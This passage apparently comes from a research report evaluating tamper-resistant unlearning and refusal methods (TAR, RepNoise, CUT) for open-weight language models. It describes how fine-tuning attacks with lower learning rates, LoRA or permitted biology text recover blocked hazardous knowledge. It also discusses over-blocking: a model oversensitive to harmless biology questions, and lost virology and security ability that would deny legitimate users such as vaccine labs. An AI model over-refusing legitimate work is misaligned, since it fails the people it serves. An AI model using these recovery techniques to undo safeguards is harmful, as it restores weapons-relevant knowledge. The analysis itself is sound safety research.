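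TAR was clearly the most resistant usable method in this comparison, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average. A developer can give up some resistance to reduce this loss. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on general questions and 39.9% on hazardous ones after attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues took the general questions from MMLU but left out the subjects related to each blocked field. The biology model's 12.6-point loss was therefore on subjects the block should not have affected. The loss in related subjects could be larger, but their paper doesn't report it.

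### Fine-tuning on other texts

For biology, the attacks included a held-out test. The attacker's data was the collection of research papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for unlearning, which TAR's training had not used. This is a demanding test because the WMDP biology questions were based on those papers. The 2025 conference version of the TAR paper gives the score for each attack:

| Attack on the biology model | Hazardous questions answered correctly |
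|---|---|
| Proxy text, standard settings | 25% |
| Held-out research papers | 24% |
| Permitted biology text | 24% |
| Proxy text, much lower learning rate | 60–61% |
| Proxy text, LoRA | 62–68% |

TAR's resistance carried over to a new source of text, the held-out papers, on which models protected with RMU recovered to 70–71%. RepNoise, by contrast, had failed when its attacker switched from BeaverTails to HEX-PHI. Tamirisa and colleagues could not find equally good held-out data for chemistry or computer security, so the results for those fields provide little evidence about other hazardous texts.

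The fine-tuning method mattered much more than the text. A likely reason is that the first steps of some attacks damage the model. Qi and colleagues suspect this because they found that those steps produced extremely large gradients and a sudden jump in the loss. If so, almost any biology text could trigger the damage at the standard settings, which would explain the good result on held-out papers. An attacker who takes smaller steps would avoid the damage.

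Tamirisa and colleagues also report that whenever hazardous accuracy stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. TAR therefore behaves much like the self-destructing models, although it isn't trained to. If the pattern also holds for the attack with permitted biology text, a legitimate user who fine-tuned on that text at the standard settings would ruin the model.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on an updated TAR model, with five random orderings of the data for each. The best run of each attack recovered more than 60% on hazardous biology. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that resistance is consistent for 500 steps and varies only in longer attacks, such as the 1,000-step runs in these tests. But a small change to the learning rate schedule made recovery reliable, even when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned only on the permitted biology text. That text should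 not have taught the model the blocked knowledge, so much of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

RepNoise had a similar weakness. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, a RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR that protects refusals. They trained it against harmful answers from an Anthropic dataset and attacked it with a different collection of harmful chats. After the attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded slightly less often than with the ordinary model, 63.9% of the time compared with 72.5%. The training also lowered the model's score on a conversation test considerably, from 8.1 to 6.3, before any attack.

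### Independent tests of general ability

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of attack in *TamperBench*. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and chose the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than a tenth, which rules out attacks that merely break the model. The attacks succeeded against every model, with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

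One of the models was a TAR-protected version of Llama 3 that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

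Hossain and colleagues also trained TAR themselves, using its default settings. Average harmfulness after deliberate attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not fall on two other models. These tests measure refusals, so they don't show how well TAR blocks weapons knowledge.

The limit of a tenth applies to the protected model's own low general score, so an attack that restores harmful answers can count as successful even though the resulting model has less than half the ordinary MMLU-Pro score. That model's advice may be of little use, but a developer could get some of the same protection by releasing a weaker model.

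### Virology and computer security

The clearest evidence on nearby subjects comes from CUT, an unlearning method by Li and colleagues that doesn't resist fine-tuning. CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on hazardous biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on hazardous computer security questions. The model's average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Its accuracy stayed about the same on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions, but fell sharply on the virology and computer security questions. Li and colleagues say that CUT removed introductory knowledge it should have kept.

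This kind of damage barely shows in an average over MMLU's 57 subjects. If two subjects each lost 40 points and all subjects counted equally, the average would fall by only 1.4 points. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still measures forgetting with WMDP and what remains with MMLU. A developer could report the score for each neighbouring subject separately with almost no extra work, since MMLU already has the questions.

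Protecting the neighbouring subjects during training is harder. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computer security for this purpose, but CUT worked better with general encyclopedia text. The biology and security texts were so close to the blocked ones that the model could relearn the blocked knowledge from them.

TAR's two released biology models may illustrate the same conflict. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the first model's leak in chat format to its general instruction data, which contained a lot of blocked material. They stopped the leak by removing this material and retraining the model. But Qi and colleagues found that the new model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and, when tested on a wider range of tasks, had lost more ability than the original tests had shown. Perhaps the removed material had also helped the model answer ordinary questions,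 though nobody has tested this.

The biology model can be fine-tuned for a permitted purpose in a distant subject. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained it on economics texts, its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they used the same low learning rate at which fine-tuning on proxy text had restored most of the hazardous biology. The test therefore doesn't show that the model can withstand stronger fine-tuning, even on economics.

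The TAR paper does not measure whether a biologist could adapt the model for legitimate work. It warns that legitimate users must keep blocked material out of their training data or the model may perform poorly. A vaccine laboratory could hardly follow this advice, because its papers are full of cell biology.

### When attackers and researchers need the same text

Whether the damage to virology counts as false triggering depends partly on the definition. Under Li and colleagues' three levels, the loss of introductory virology is false triggering, but the loss of expert virology is intended. A vaccine developer would count both as false triggering, since the work requires expert virology.

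EncoderLock reduced accuracy on rifles, perhaps because they have barrels like tanks, but a better encoder could in principle learn the visible differences between the two. By contrast, a vaccine developer and an attacker may use exactly the same virology paper. The permitted data and the attacker's data are then equally far from any proxy in the bound derived from Ben-David and colleagues, and a model given only the text must treat both people alike, however well it is trained.

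Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to understand the same paper, and one of them intends harm. Blocking the model from helping with that paper hinders the attacker and the 999 others. We can't judge whether this is worthwhile from accuracy figures alone, because it depends on how much damage the attacker could do, how much the others need the model, and whether the attacker could find the information elsewhere.

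Li and colleagues argue for accepting the loss for viral vectors, which are modified viruses that can deliver genes into cells. They acknowledge that viral vectors greatly benefit gene therapy but believe that wide public access to knowledge about them has little value and could be harmful. Viral vectors are the subject of 345 of their 1,520 biology questions, so this judgement affects a large part of the benchmark. The argument is reasonable if few specialists need the knowledge and they can get it another way.

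The same researchers are more doubtful about the other two fields. They warn that unlearning computer security may harm defenders as much as attackers. One of the keywords that CUT uses to identify dangerous knowledge is "penetration testing", the profession of looking for security weaknesses with the owner's permission. Li and colleagues did not try unlearning chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues nevertheless applied TAR to all three fields.

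The case for blocking therefore seems strongest for narrow topics in biology and weakest for computer security. Even in biology, the case is much stronger for blocking selected expert topics than for a block that uses cell biology as its proxy.

Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the restricted model and letting approved researchers use the full one through a controlled service. The provider would check who the researchers are and what they intend to do, which cannot be determined from the text. This could work alongside an open release if the company published only the restricted weights. But it would not help a laboratory that must keep its data on its own machines, and the full model would be protected by access controls rather than its training.
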